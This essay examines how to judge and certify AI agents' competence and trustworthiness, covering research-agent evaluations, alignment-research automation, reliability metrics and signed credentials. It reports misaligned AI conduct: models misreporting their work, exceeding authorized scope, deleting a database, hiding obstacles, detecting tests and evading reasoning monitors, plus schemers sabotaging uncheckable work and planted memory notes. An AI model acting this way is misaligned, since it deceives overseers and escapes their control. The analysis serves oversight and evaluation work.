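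In such roles, even a poor candidate can be useful. Suppose an attempt costs $a$, a check costs $v$ and the agent succeeds with probability $p$. If the checks are always right and the attempts are independent, a correct result costs $(a+v)/p$ on average. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time, at $5 per attempt and $20 per check, produces correct results for $125 each. If a human expert charges $1,000 for the same work, the agent is much cheaper. But if only that expert can check the agent's work, and charges $1,000 per check, a correct result from the agent costs $5,025.

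An easy check may also cover less than the person relying on it wants. A proof checker confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a mathematician must still decide whether that statement expresses the intended theorem. Similarly, a repaired air conditioner may work today even though the repair will ruin the compressor by next summer.

Strategic advice is much harder to check. A company that follows advice to stay out of a market never learns what would have happened if it had entered. Even when outcomes are visible, the company may make only one such decision a year, and it would need about 150 independent decisions to tell an adviser who is right 60% of the time from one who is right 50% of the time. That figure assumes a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing the difference.

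The company could ask the adviser to include predictions that can be checked within months, such as a competitor's next price or a supplier's answer to an offer. A good record on these would be evidence that the adviser judges the market well, but weaker evidence that its ten-year plan is sound.

In long-term research, the experts may also all be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues mention the luminiferous aether, a medium that most nineteenth-century physicists believed light waves travelled through. Physicists gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. A panel of leading physicists in 1880 would probably have failed a candidate who denied that the aether existed.

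### An AI agent as researcher

Some of a researcher's work is fairly easy for others to check, such as writing code that runs, and some is harder to check, such as deciding when to abandon an idea. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested both together in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using examiners who had already worked on the question. Their test used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. An agent worked on a central question from each paper without seeing the paper, and one of the paper's authors then graded the agent's work as a conference reviewer would. The researchers call this a shadow evaluation.

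One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data in a table differ in kind from the data a model learned from. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had six days, $3,000 for model usage, separate credits for experiments and full access to the web.

The agents handled the engineering. They debugged rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, although the researchers had to fix one fault in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

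The research itself failed. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas got 2 and the paper on tables got 1. Both reviewers criticized the choice of data and experiments. The agent working on tables tried a few signals from inside the model, found they didn't work and concluded that no such signal would. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

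Each agent could also send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the paper. In fifteen rounds, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. These results don't show that it could replace the experts, because both papers were bad and the reviewer may reject every paper. A more lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports. A relying party should choose the appraisers itself and test them on good work as well as bad.

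The evidence comes from only five runs on two questions. Two were pilot runs whose papers the researchers thought too weak to send to the original authors. Another used GPT-5.6 Sol in its own scaffold, Codex, on the question about tables. It found better data but made many of the same mistakes, and it spent its whole budget in just over two days. An agent that succeeded half the time would fail both questions one time in four, so the two scores are weak evidence of how often such agents succeed. Developers have since released stronger models.

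The graders were co-authors of the study, had their own answers to the questions and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. Bias could have lowered the scores, but it probably doesn't explain the rejections, because the faults were specific, the AI reviewer had also found many of them, and both papers broke the conference's page limit.

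Blind review at a conference would remove some of these biases but add a lot of chance. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and report only those accepted, much as an unqualified agent can retake a test under new names until it passes.

Shadow evaluation addresses the problem Socrates raised by using fellow craftsmen as examiners. This works when the candidate knows no more than they do. A candidate that knew more might reach a better answer by an unfamiliar route, and the examiners could mistake that answer for an error.

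### Trusting AI systems with alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as intended. Carlsmith wants AI systems to do much of it, because people may be too slow if AI speeds up the development of more powerful systems. He asks when anyone could trust alignment research that AI systems do at the level of the best human researchers, and distinguishes three kinds of research by how people judge them.

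| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A measured figure improves | Reducing how often a model cheats |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Testing whether an audit can find a model's hidden objective |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing about it | Describing a danger that nobody can test for yet |

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about normal science, where people have a good record of telling strong work from weak. He is more worried about conceptual research, where disagreements can last indefinitely. He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to find out which ways of judging AI research are reliable.

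Researchers could, for example, keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reach those results with the model's help. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helps people find them. They could also train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones that people can still mark. If it does well, it would have a track record, in Goldman's terms, that gives people some evidence for trusting it on problems too hard for anyone to mark.

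That inference fails if the model is scheming, that is, secretly pursuing its own aims. A scheming model could do honest work on every problem that people can check and sabotage the rest. Carlsmith therefore requires developers to prevent or detect scheming, or find a way to get safe, high-quality work from a model that schemes. They also need enough time, computing power and staff.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute raise probably the strongest objection, because it applies even if no model is scheming. Before deploying a new system, a developer needs an overall estimate of how likely it is to be dangerous. This estimate has to come from indirect tests, because nobody can get it by releasing the system and watching what it does. People must judge what each test shows and how far the tests share the same weaknesses. If their judgement is systematically flawed, training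 a model to satisfy them will not correct the flaws, and the final estimate may look convincing but be badly wrong.

Suppose five tests would each miss a dangerous system 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five miss it about once in 3,000 cases. But if there is a 5% chance that a shared false assumption makes all five miss it, the risk is at least 5%, more than 150 times as high. The overall estimate could therefore be wrong even if each test report is accurate. In most sciences, later work would expose the mistake, but here the developer might discover it only after deploying the system.

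Carlsmith concedes that combining the evidence is partly conceptual work, and that a mistake in a safety assessment may leave no second chance. A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that people can eventually tell from revenue whether AI has become more capable, but must rely on their own fallible judgement to tell whether it is aligned. The main disagreement is over how much AI help the conceptual part needs. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can do most of it themselves until they have AI researchers they can trust. Bowkis and colleagues reply that even routine experiments require judgement calls, such as which kinds of bad behaviour an automated search should look for.

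The shadow evaluations give each side some support. The human experts easily recognized bad experimental work, as Carlsmith would expect. But the agent that tried a few signals and declared that none would work made the kind of judgement that worries Bowkis and colleagues. An agent could make the same mistake in a safety report that says it found no sign of scheming. Readers would need to know how many signs the agent had looked for and whether a scheming model would have shown any of them.

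## Competence and trustworthiness

A test of skill would not reveal that the model Carlsmith worries about is scheming, because the model has the skills being tested. Likewise, a test of accounting skill would not show an employer that a gifted accountant steals. Management researchers and philosophers have both tried to say what such candidates lack.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what somebody else does, whether or not one can monitor or control them. By this definition, a firm that approves every payment before it leaves the bank can work happily with a bookkeeper it doesn't trust, because it has left itself little to lose. The model names three characteristics that make somebody worth trusting:

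- Ability: the skills that matter in a particular area. A company may trust an engineer with its calculations but not with the first call to an important customer.
- Benevolence: a wish to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it.
- Integrity: keeping to principles that the person who trusts finds acceptable.

Competence, honesty and goodwill can each be present without the others. A mentor may know the company well and be scrupulously honest, yet feel no attachment to a junior colleague who admits a mistake, and may use the admission for the company's benefit. A kind mentor who doesn't know whom to talk to can also damage the colleague's career.

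Whether an AI agent is benevolent towards a user depends on whose good it serves. A pharmacy chain's agent could serve the chain well by steering patients towards more expensive drugs, and a patient would be wrong to take its helpful tone for benevolence. Integrity is easier to observe, since an outsider can compare what an agent reports with what it did. Mayer and colleagues expect integrity to matter most early in a relationship, before the parties have learned about each other's benevolence. Most relationships with AI agents are at this early stage, and they may stay there if the developer replaces the model every few months.

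Predictable behaviour is not enough for trust. If a manager always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict the punishment, so they keep bad news to themselves.

### Reliance and trust

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier argues that trusting people depends on their good will, while merely relying on them can rest on habit, fear or self-interest. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, for example, relied on his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Her later lecture *Trust* adds that trust also involves believing the other person is competent.

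Baier also treats trust as a three-part relation, in which one person trusts another with something that matters. The trusted person usually has some discretion about how to look after it, and can go wrong by taking on more than they were entrusted with. Her example is a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. He may mean well, but he has been an untrustworthy babysitter.

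Later critics pointed out that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting the victim, so trust must involve more than reliance on good will. Others object that Baier looks at trust mainly from the perspective of the person who trusts. A person who accepts trust takes on an obligation, which may explain why breaking that trust is a betrayal and not just a disappointment.

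Reliance clearly applies to AI systems. Whether trust in Baier's sense also applies depends on whether an AI system can have good will or take on an obligation, which is much harder to settle. A cautious user could say that she relies on the agent and trusts the company behind it. But unlike a clock, an agent has discretion, so it can overstep its task by painting the nursery, whether or not it has any feelings about the family.

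For a relying party's purposes, an agent is trustworthy if it stays within its role and reports truthfully on its work, even when nobody is checking.

### Two bookkeepers

Suppose a firm with 1,000 invoices a month is considering two AI bookkeepers. The first never makes a mistake, but about once a month it pays a small sum into its own account and records the payment as a software fee. The second gets 8% of its entries wrong but reports every error by the end of the day.

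The candid bookkeeper makes 80 errors a month. If each takes six minutes to correct, a person spends eight hours on them, compared with about 67 hours to make all 1,000 entries at four minutes each. The accurate bookkeeper needs no corrections. Even an auditor who counted its false entry as an error would rate it 99.9% accurate.

| Role | Accurate bookkeeper | Candid bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating tax on figures that a person supplies | Yes | Yes, if there is time for corrections |
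| Entering invoices, with no access to the bank | Yes, if someone else confirms that the invoices are real | Yes |
| Drafting payments for a person to approve | Only if the person checks every payee | Yes |
| Making payments alone | No | Only if the bank can reverse them |

The firm can rely on the accurate bookkeeper to get the sums right, as the neighbours relied on Kant's habits, without trusting it with the bank account. But denying it access to the account removes only one opportunity for dishonesty. A bookkeeper that takes money when it can may also invent an invoice or favour a supplier that pays it, and the firm has to anticipate these possibilities.

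The candid bookkeeper looks like the better choice for most of this work, but it is less realistic. To report every error, it must recognize every error, and the coding agents in earlier tests were far from doing that. If it noticed only 60% of its mistakes, 32 wrong entries a month would go unreported, and somebody would have to check all 1,000 entries to find them. Ability and integrity may be separable in principle, but the accuracy of an honest agent's reports still depends on how well it knows what it has done.

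### Reliability

An average success rate would not describe either bookkeeper well. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller description, drawn from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill. It divides reliability into four dimensions and uses twelve measures across them.

| Dimension | Question | What the researchers measure |
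|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing when it repeats a task? | Results, types of action, order of actions, and use of time and money |
| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | Success after tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it will fail? | Calibration, discrimination and Brier score |
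| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Share of tasks without violations, and severity of the violations |

To measure consistency of results, the researchers run each task several times. If the agent succeeds in a share $\hat{p}_t$ of its attempts at task $t$, its score over $T$ tasks is

$$\text{Consistency} = 1 - \frac{4}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat{p}_t(1-\hat{p}_t)$$

Suppose two agents both succeed 80% of the time. One always completes the same eight tasks out of ten and fails the other two, so it scores 1. The other completes every task in four attempts out of five, so it scores $1 - 4 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.36$. An employer can give the consistent agent the eight kinds of task it handles and keep the rest. The inconsistent agent may fail any task, and its chance of getting the same task right five times in a row is only about 33%. But the score must be read alongside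 the success rate, because an agent that fails every task every time also scores 1.

Robustness is an agent's success rate under changed conditions divided by its success rate under normal conditions, with a maximum of 1. An agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 60% when users phrase their requests differently scores 0.75.

The safety score multiplies how often an agent breaks a rule by how serious the violations are:

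$$R_{\text{safety}} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times E(\text{severity} \mid \text{violation})$$

A minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1. An agent that commits minor violations in 4% of tasks therefore scores the same, 0.99, as one that commits serious violations in 1%. Most employers would not consider the two equal if a serious violation could mean deleting a company's database, as Replit's coding assistant did despite instructions forbidding it. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster, and they recommend treating any deterioration in safety as a hard constraint.

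The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest being GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents did 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, running each task five times. Over the 24 months in which the models were released, accuracy rose a good deal but overall reliability rose only a little. The gain in reliability was moderate on the customer-service tasks and barely visible on GAIA.

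Results still varied a lot between runs, even in the newest models. Agents tended to choose the same types of action each time but in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well with broken tools and renamed data fields, but many did worse when a request was reworded, which is worrying for any role that involves the public. Calibration had improved noticeably. Discrimination, the ability of a model to tell its successes from its failures, had improved in customer service but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models were worse at it.

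The newest models also broke fewer rules. Serious violations were rare, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind. But 130 attempts, from five runs of each of 26 tasks, are too few to rule out rare serious violations. The researchers also used only one scaffold per benchmark and had a language model judge the violations, so another set-up could give a different profile.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant if somebody reviews its work, but unacceptable if nobody does. They also warn that a consistent, robust and well-calibrated agent may still pursue aims its user doesn't share. The accurate bookkeeper would do very well on three of their four dimensions, and would lose points on the fourth, safety, only if the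 test gave it access to money and the judge noticed the software fee.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI faced a version of this choice in September 2026. On September 28, it said it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In internal tests, the model had behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorized task without asking.

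According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, GPT-6.1 Astra had also improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", where a model stops before it has finished. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permissions and having it push through obstacles. The two are hard to separate in training because an obstacle may be a broken link, which the agent should work around, or a missing permission, which it should respect. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes carried on by using outside tools and services even when that could be unsafe.

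GPT-6.1's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had done very well at staying within scope. OpenAI's launch announcement of September 3, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test in which a model is given a difficult or impossible task and might exceed its scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Six days later, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. GPT-6.1 followed in less than a month and did worse at staying within scope. A relying party that had approved GPT-6 Astra for its restraint would have had no reason to extend the approval to GPT-6.1.

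It is encouraging that the tests found the problem and that OpenAI gave up a planned product because of it. But OpenAI ran the tests itself, and the press accounts give no failure rates, so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company will look for the cause, keep the same base model for later versions and use training that rewards the correct behaviour. This training may work if the graders notice the failures.

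OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. According to the company's summary, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. An agent with this fault might fail to open three bank statements, not mention it, and deliver accounts that look complete. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. thezvi argues that unchanged scores mean the situation has worsened, because he expects the tests to become more misleading.

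### When a candidate seeks the role

People have long been suspicious of those who want power. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates argues that good people take office mainly to avoid being ruled by somebody worse. Applied to an AI agent, the argument might run like this:

1. Some agents have aims of their own that a role would serve, such as access to money or continued operation.
2. These agents are more likely to seek the role than agents without such aims.
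3. They are also more likely to misuse it.
4. So the fact that an agent seeks a role is evidence that it will misuse it.

Mayer and colleagues cite psychology studies from the 1950s in which listeners considered a speaker less trustworthy if the speaker had something to gain by lying. The studies don't show how often such speakers lie.

The argument's strength depends on the second premise. Suppose 5% of agents have aims that the role would serve, and all of them apply. If only 20% of the other agents apply, about 21% of applicants have such aims, roughly four times the share among all agents. If operators instruct every agent to apply, the share among applicants is still 5%, so applying is no evidence of such aims.

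Most agents today probably apply because somebody told them to. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) studies agents that operate a person's online accounts, and treats their authority as derived from the user. Such an agent claims no entitlement of its own and may do only what the user could already do. The suspicion then moves to whoever gave the instruction, but it remains because the agent's provider may spend too little on safety when some of the harm falls on other people.

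Wanting a role can also be a good sign. Nurses apply for nursing jobs partly because they are good at nursing, so willingness alone is not a reason to reject an applicant. An agent may also ask for more access only because it expects to need it for the job. This is less worrying than wanting access for its own sake, but GPT-6.1 Astra shows that determination to finish a task can also lead an agent to exceed its limits.

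The bare fact of an application is therefore weak evidence. What the agent asks for, and what it does when it doesn't get it, should be more informative. The firm could examine a bookkeeper in several ways:

- Read the instructions. If they tell the agent to apply, remove that line and see whether it still does.
- Offer two versions of the role that are equally good for entering invoices, one of which also gives access to the bank. An agent that is only following instructions has no reason to prefer the wider one. The firm should vary the order, since agents often take the first offer.
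- Refuse the request. An agent that drops the matter is behaving differently from one that tries another employee or looks for a password.
- Ask about weaknesses that would cost it the role, and compare the answers with its test results.

Suppose the agent picks the version with bank access in 45 of 50 trials, with the versions presented in random order. That is too often to be chance, but the agent may only have learned that tasks go better with more permissions. The firm can test this by repeating the trials after making clear to the agent that the extra access will never be useful. If the preference persists, this innocent explanation becomes much less likely. The agent's own account of its choice would be weak evidence, because it could give the same account whatever its motive.

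### Why conduct is harder to certify than skill

Every invoice tests whether a bookkeeper can enter invoices accurately, but very few test whether it will steal. Suppose the accurate bookkeeper gets a safe chance to pay itself once in every 500 invoices and takes half of these chances, or about one a month. In a trial with 200 invoices, it has about an 82% chance of stealing nothing. The candid bookkeeper would make about 16 errors in the same trial, so the firm would see its weakness on the first day and would probably hire the bookkeeper that steals.

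The firm could plant opportunities instead of waiting for them. If it plants 30 and the bookkeeper takes each with a probability of one half, the chance that it takes none is about one in a billion. But if the bookkeeper recognizes nine out of ten planted opportunities and behaves well whenever it does, that chance rises to about 21%. Planting more would help, provided they didn't become easier to recognize.

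Passing a test is better evidence of skill than of honesty. A candidate that cannot keep accounts will also fail to keep them for an examiner, unless it has seen the answers, so good work in a test is fairly direct evidence of skill. Good conduct is weaker evidence of honesty, because a dishonest candidate can behave well while it is being tested. Bad conduct is more informative. A single theft during a trial is strong evidence of dishonesty, whereas a single wrong entry is very weak evidence of incompetence.

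A larger role also brings more opportunities for misconduct. If an AI bookkeeper has only entered invoices, its record doesn't show how it would behave with the bank password, because it has never had the chance to misuse it. A firm may still give it the password because that record is long and clean.

The firm can make its decision depend less on the agent's character. It can have the bank pay only suppliers on a list that the agent cannot edit, and compare the agent's monthly report with the bank's statement. The accurate bookkeeper could then do most of the job, and the bank would block its software fee.

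## What a digital credential can prove about an agent

A digital credential is a statement about an agent that an identified party signs and a relying party can check by computer. For example, a firm that has tested a bookkeeping agent for accuracy and honesty can use a credential to share the result with other firms in a fraction of a second. Those firms still have to decide whether to believe the result. A letter would be less useful because anyone can forge one, and it doesn't show that the agent now applying for a job is the one the firm tested.

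### How a verifiable credential works

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, publishes a general format called a verifiable credential. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.0* gives the example of a university that issues degrees. The university is the issuer, the graduate who keeps the degree is the holder, and an employer who checks it is the verifier. The subject is whoever the credential describes, which in this example is also the graduate.

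Suppose that a laboratory has tested the agent that reviews supplier contracts, and that a second manufacturer is thinking of using it. The credential would work as follows:

1. The laboratory, as issuer, writes down its claims. They might state that the agent reviewed 58 of 60 routine contracts correctly on a certain date, with a certain model and set of tools. The agent is the subject, and the laboratory identifies it by a public key, a long number that anyone may know.
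2. The laboratory signs the text. Its software computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single character of the text changes, and combines it with a secret key. Anyone who has the laboratory's public key can check the signature, but only the secret key can produce it.
3. The agent or its operator, as holder, stores the credential.
4. The second manufacturer, as verifier, sends the agent a random number. The agent signs the credential together with this number, using its own secret key. A thief who had only copied the credential could not do this.
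5. The manufacturer checks both signatures and the expiry date, and confirms that the credential describes this agent and that it trusts the laboratory.
6. It also checks whether the laboratory has revoked the credential, which means withdrawn it early.

An issuer can revoke a credential when a problem arises that nobody foresaw when setting the expiry date. If the laboratory discovers in March that its answer key was wrong, it can revoke a credential that was valid until December, but the credential will still look sound to anyone who doesn't check whether it has been revoked.

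The laboratory's signature proves that somebody with its secret key signed exactly this text, but not that the text is true. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024) states that verifiability "does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein". If Character Technologies had signed a statement that its character Emilie was a licensed psychiatrist, every cryptographic check would have succeeded. The signature would still have been useful to Pennsylvania, because the company could hardly have denied making the claim.

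When equal numbers of reliable and poor agents take the ten-task test described earlier, 86% of those that pass are reliable. If half of the poor agents that fail then forge a certificate, only 63% of certificate holders are reliable. Signatures stop these forgeries and bring the share back to 86%, but raising it further would require a better test.

### The listings that agents publish now

Agent2Agent (A2A), one of the two main protocols for connecting agents, has each service publish a file called an agent card. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the card must give the agent's name, description, version and technical interfaces, along with a list of skills, each with an identifier, name, description and tags. The card must also include a "capabilities" field, but this covers technical features, such as whether the agent can send its answer piece by piece.

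Mittal's complaint that listings have no field for success rates or evidence applies to both this list and the one Google Cloud publishes for an older version of the card. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes agents as working together based on "declared capabilities", which they declare in the card.

Version 1.0 of A2A supports signed agent cards but does not require them. As the Agentic AI Foundation explains, the signing software first puts the card's contents into a standard order, so that the same card always produces the same hash. According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a client should verify a signature if there is one, but needs its own policy on which signers to accept and what to do when a key is revoked.

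AG2's *Card Signing*, a guide to one software kit for building agents, explains that somebody who intercepts an unsigned card could redirect work to another server, remove a login requirement or add skills that the agent doesn't have. But a signature doesn't stop a publisher from listing such skills on its own card. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the security company Trustwave of how a malicious agent could use its card to win most of the available tasks without faking its identity.

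A registry may not catch this either. Google Cloud's *JSON schemas* explains that its registry checks an uploaded card against the official format before listing it, so an exaggerated claim in the correct format would pass that check.

The other main protocol, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), connects agents to tools. A tool's provider can annotate the tool's description with a title and four yes-or-no hints (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The hints state whether the tool only reads data, whether it can destroy data, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether the tool interacts with the outside world. If the provider omits the hint about destroying data, software should assume that the tool can do so.

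None of the Model Context Protocol's hints about a tool covers how often the tool works, and under the protocol, clients should not trust a hint unless they trust the server that supplied it. Model Context Protocol also lists several draft proposals for further annotations, including one on trust and sensitivity.

### Credentials with evidence behind them

The *AgentDID* design goes further by putting a benchmark score in the credential. Before signing, the issuer would confirm who created the agent, test its tools and run benchmarks suited to its declared field. The credential would then give the benchmark's name and version, the score and a link to the full report.

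In Xu and colleagues' example credential, an agent scores 0.785 out of 1 on a benchmark called AgentBench. That is the average of four scores, which range from 0.89 for lateral thinking to 0.68 for working with an operating system. A relying party that needs operating system skills can see that they are the agent's weakest of the four. The example also includes a hash of the test data, whose first seven characters match the hash of an empty file. The hash is surely a placeholder, but an issuer could sign the credential without replacing it and the signature would be valid.

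The prototype does much less than the design, because its issuer fills in a template with the agent's identifier and signs it without running any benchmark. Xu and colleagues found that registering an identity on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain took about 15 seconds and would have cost about $0.88 on the real one. A full check between two agents took about 13.5 seconds, whether one pair or 50 pairs ran it at once. Agents can therefore exchange such credentials without much delay or expense, but the experiments provide no evidence that the scores predict anything. The security proof also assumes that issuers do their job correctly.

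Xu and colleagues propose that the issuer confirm the agent's model by asking for a new piece of text and checking it for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that some models leave in their writing. The verifier would also set the agent a small task just before hiring it, such as summarizing a text and computing its hash. Both checks seem vulnerable because a weak agent could forward the request to a better one, return the answer, and then do the paid work itself.

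*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes grading agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load, for example to fill in a tax form. Each skill would have one of four levels, which would determine when the agent must ask a person before doing something irreversible.

| Level | Evidence | Irreversible actions that need a person's approval |
|---|---|---|
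| Unverified | None | All |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill | Those outside the skill's declared permissions |
| Tested | The skill has also passed tests designed to make it misbehave | The same, with extra checks of the log |
| Formal | A program can check a proof that the skill keeps to its permissions | The same |

The purpose is to save people's attention. Metere argues that people who must approve every action soon approve them all without reading them. A signature alone does not raise a skill above the lowest level, because it shows who endorsed the skill but not how it behaves.

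Metere's first paper only sketches the tests for the third level and calls the fourth aspirational. Eight days later, *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) reported working tools for the fourth level, with 53 software tests and a demonstration on a sample skill. The proof treats the language model as an unpredictable source of requests and aims to show that only permitted requests get through. It does not cover the model itself.

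These levels concern permission, not competence. A contract-reviewing skill that read only the contract files and wrote only to the reports folder could reach the highest level and still miss every clause on unlimited liability.

*TessIndex*, by Goenka, Pathak and Asthana (2026), would require agents to demonstrate their abilities by performing a trial task. The task would run inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer chip that can produce a signed report of the code it ran. Several independent verifiers would compare the record with conditions set in advance, and the system would store the result on a blockchain, where nobody could change it unnoticed.

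Such a credential would be good evidence that the agent completed the trial task. But the agent's creator chooses the test conditions from a library and sets the required result, so the creator of a poor agent can choose an easy test. Passing one task also proves little, since an agent that fails 40% of such tasks still has a 60% chance of passing. And if the agent gets its answers from a model on somebody else's server, the protected chip runs only the program that sends the questions.

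Goenka and colleagues describe the design in detail but leave to future work both its empirical evaluation and the study of attacks such as fake capability claims. Conditions that software can check would also suit some roles better than others. A program can confirm that an agent bought the right item, but it usually can't confirm that the agent gave sound advice on a contract.

*Skillsets on the Chain* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an automatic checker that compares AI models' claims with their abilities. The checker correctly classified 50 models, 40 with honest descriptions and 10 with false ones. But ten is a small sample, and a checker that missed one false description in four on average would still catch all ten about 6% of the time.

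The checker did less well on 171 skills from ClawHub, a public collection, where it judged about 84% of 1,478 features correctly. A credential based on those judgements would be wrong about roughly one feature in six. That may still be better than relying on the skills' descriptions alone. Gao and colleagues cite a study in which 80% of skills did not match their descriptions.

### What the credential belongs to

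A test result describes the agent on the day of the test, so someone has to decide how much of the agent can change before the result no longer applies. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a certificate tied to a particular model version and set of tools. The certificate extends X.509, the certificate format websites use to prove their identity.

The certificate names the model's provider and version, and contains a single hash computed from all the agent's tools and their permissions. Whenever the agent requests access to something, software recomputes the hash from the agent's current tools and denies access if the two hashes don't match. If an agent certified to write and test code later installed a web browser, an ordinary certificate would remain valid, but this one would stop working until a person or organization approved the change.

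The check takes about 97 microseconds, so an agent could be checked before every action. Zhou built the system and tried five live attacks on it, including an added tool, a secretly altered tool and a forged certificate. The system detected all five, though Zhou designed both the attacks and the defence. None of these tests measured how well an agent did its work. The certificate can therefore tie a test result to an agent, but somebody else has to produce the result.

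The certificate also has two weak points. If a tool's code is secret, the hash covers only its public description, so the vendor can change what the tool does without changing the hash. The certificate identifies the model by name and version, so it stays valid even if somebody substitutes a different model under the same name and version.

To see which changes should matter, suppose the contract-reviewing agent has one credential recording a test result and another recording its permission to review routine contracts.

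| What changes | Should the test result still count? | Should the permission still count? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | No, until the agent passes again | No |
| Standing instructions | No, until the agent passes again | No, until the company approves them |
| Tools | Not if the change could affect reviews | Not if the agent gains new powers |
| Memory | Yes, within limits set by the test | Yes |
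| Operator | Yes, if everything else stays the same | No |

A new model version should void earlier test results even if it is better on average, because it may show less restraint, as GPT-6.1 Astra did. A model that improves at contract law may also start filling gaps in incomplete contracts, which the old test result would not show.

Standing instructions need the same strictness, because a single sentence can change an agent's behaviour, as it did with Gemini's tool descriptions. Zhou's hash covers tools and their permissions, so the company would need a second hash for its instructions. The requests a purchasing manager types during a review don't need the same strictness, because the agent will receive new ones every day and the test should already have included awkward ones.

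Tools are harder because they change often. If an agent has ten tools and each is updated four times a year, a rule that any change voids the certificate will interrupt the work about every nine days. The company could repeat a short test after an ordinary update and keep the full examination for larger changes. Adding a tool that sends email should always count as a large change, even if the agent's reviews stay equally accurate, because the company approved an agent that couldn't send anything.

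The agent's memory changes with every contract, so if any change in memory voided the certificate, it would last for only one review. Zhou therefore leaves memory and preferences out of the hash, but this means the certificate stays valid even if someone plants a false note in the agent's memory. A note that "the board has accepted unlimited liability for this supplier" could make a good agent pass a terrible contract. Zhou's system keeps a log that helps investigators trace planted text, but only afterwards. The company could also test the agent with false notes and restrict who can write to its memory.

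If a new company takes over an agent and runs exactly the same model, instructions and tools, the agent should review contracts just as well as before. But the first company's permission to see confidential files doesn't extend to whoever buys the business, and the relying party needs to know who will answer for mistakes. The new operator can also change everything else in the table, so the verifier should ask for fresh proof that it hasn't.

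Sellers may not want to reveal all these details to competitors. Zhou describes a method that lets an agent prove, for example, that its model is on an approved list without revealing which model it is. Checking such a proof takes about 14 milliseconds, much less than a normal tool call. But a verifier who doesn't learn the model version can't compare it with the version in the test report.

A certificate also covers only one agent's part of the work. Suppose one agent turns scanned contracts into text and a second agent reviews that text. If nobody can verify the first agent, even a perfect check of the second shows only that it handled the text it received, which may already be missing a clause.

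### Detecting a substituted model

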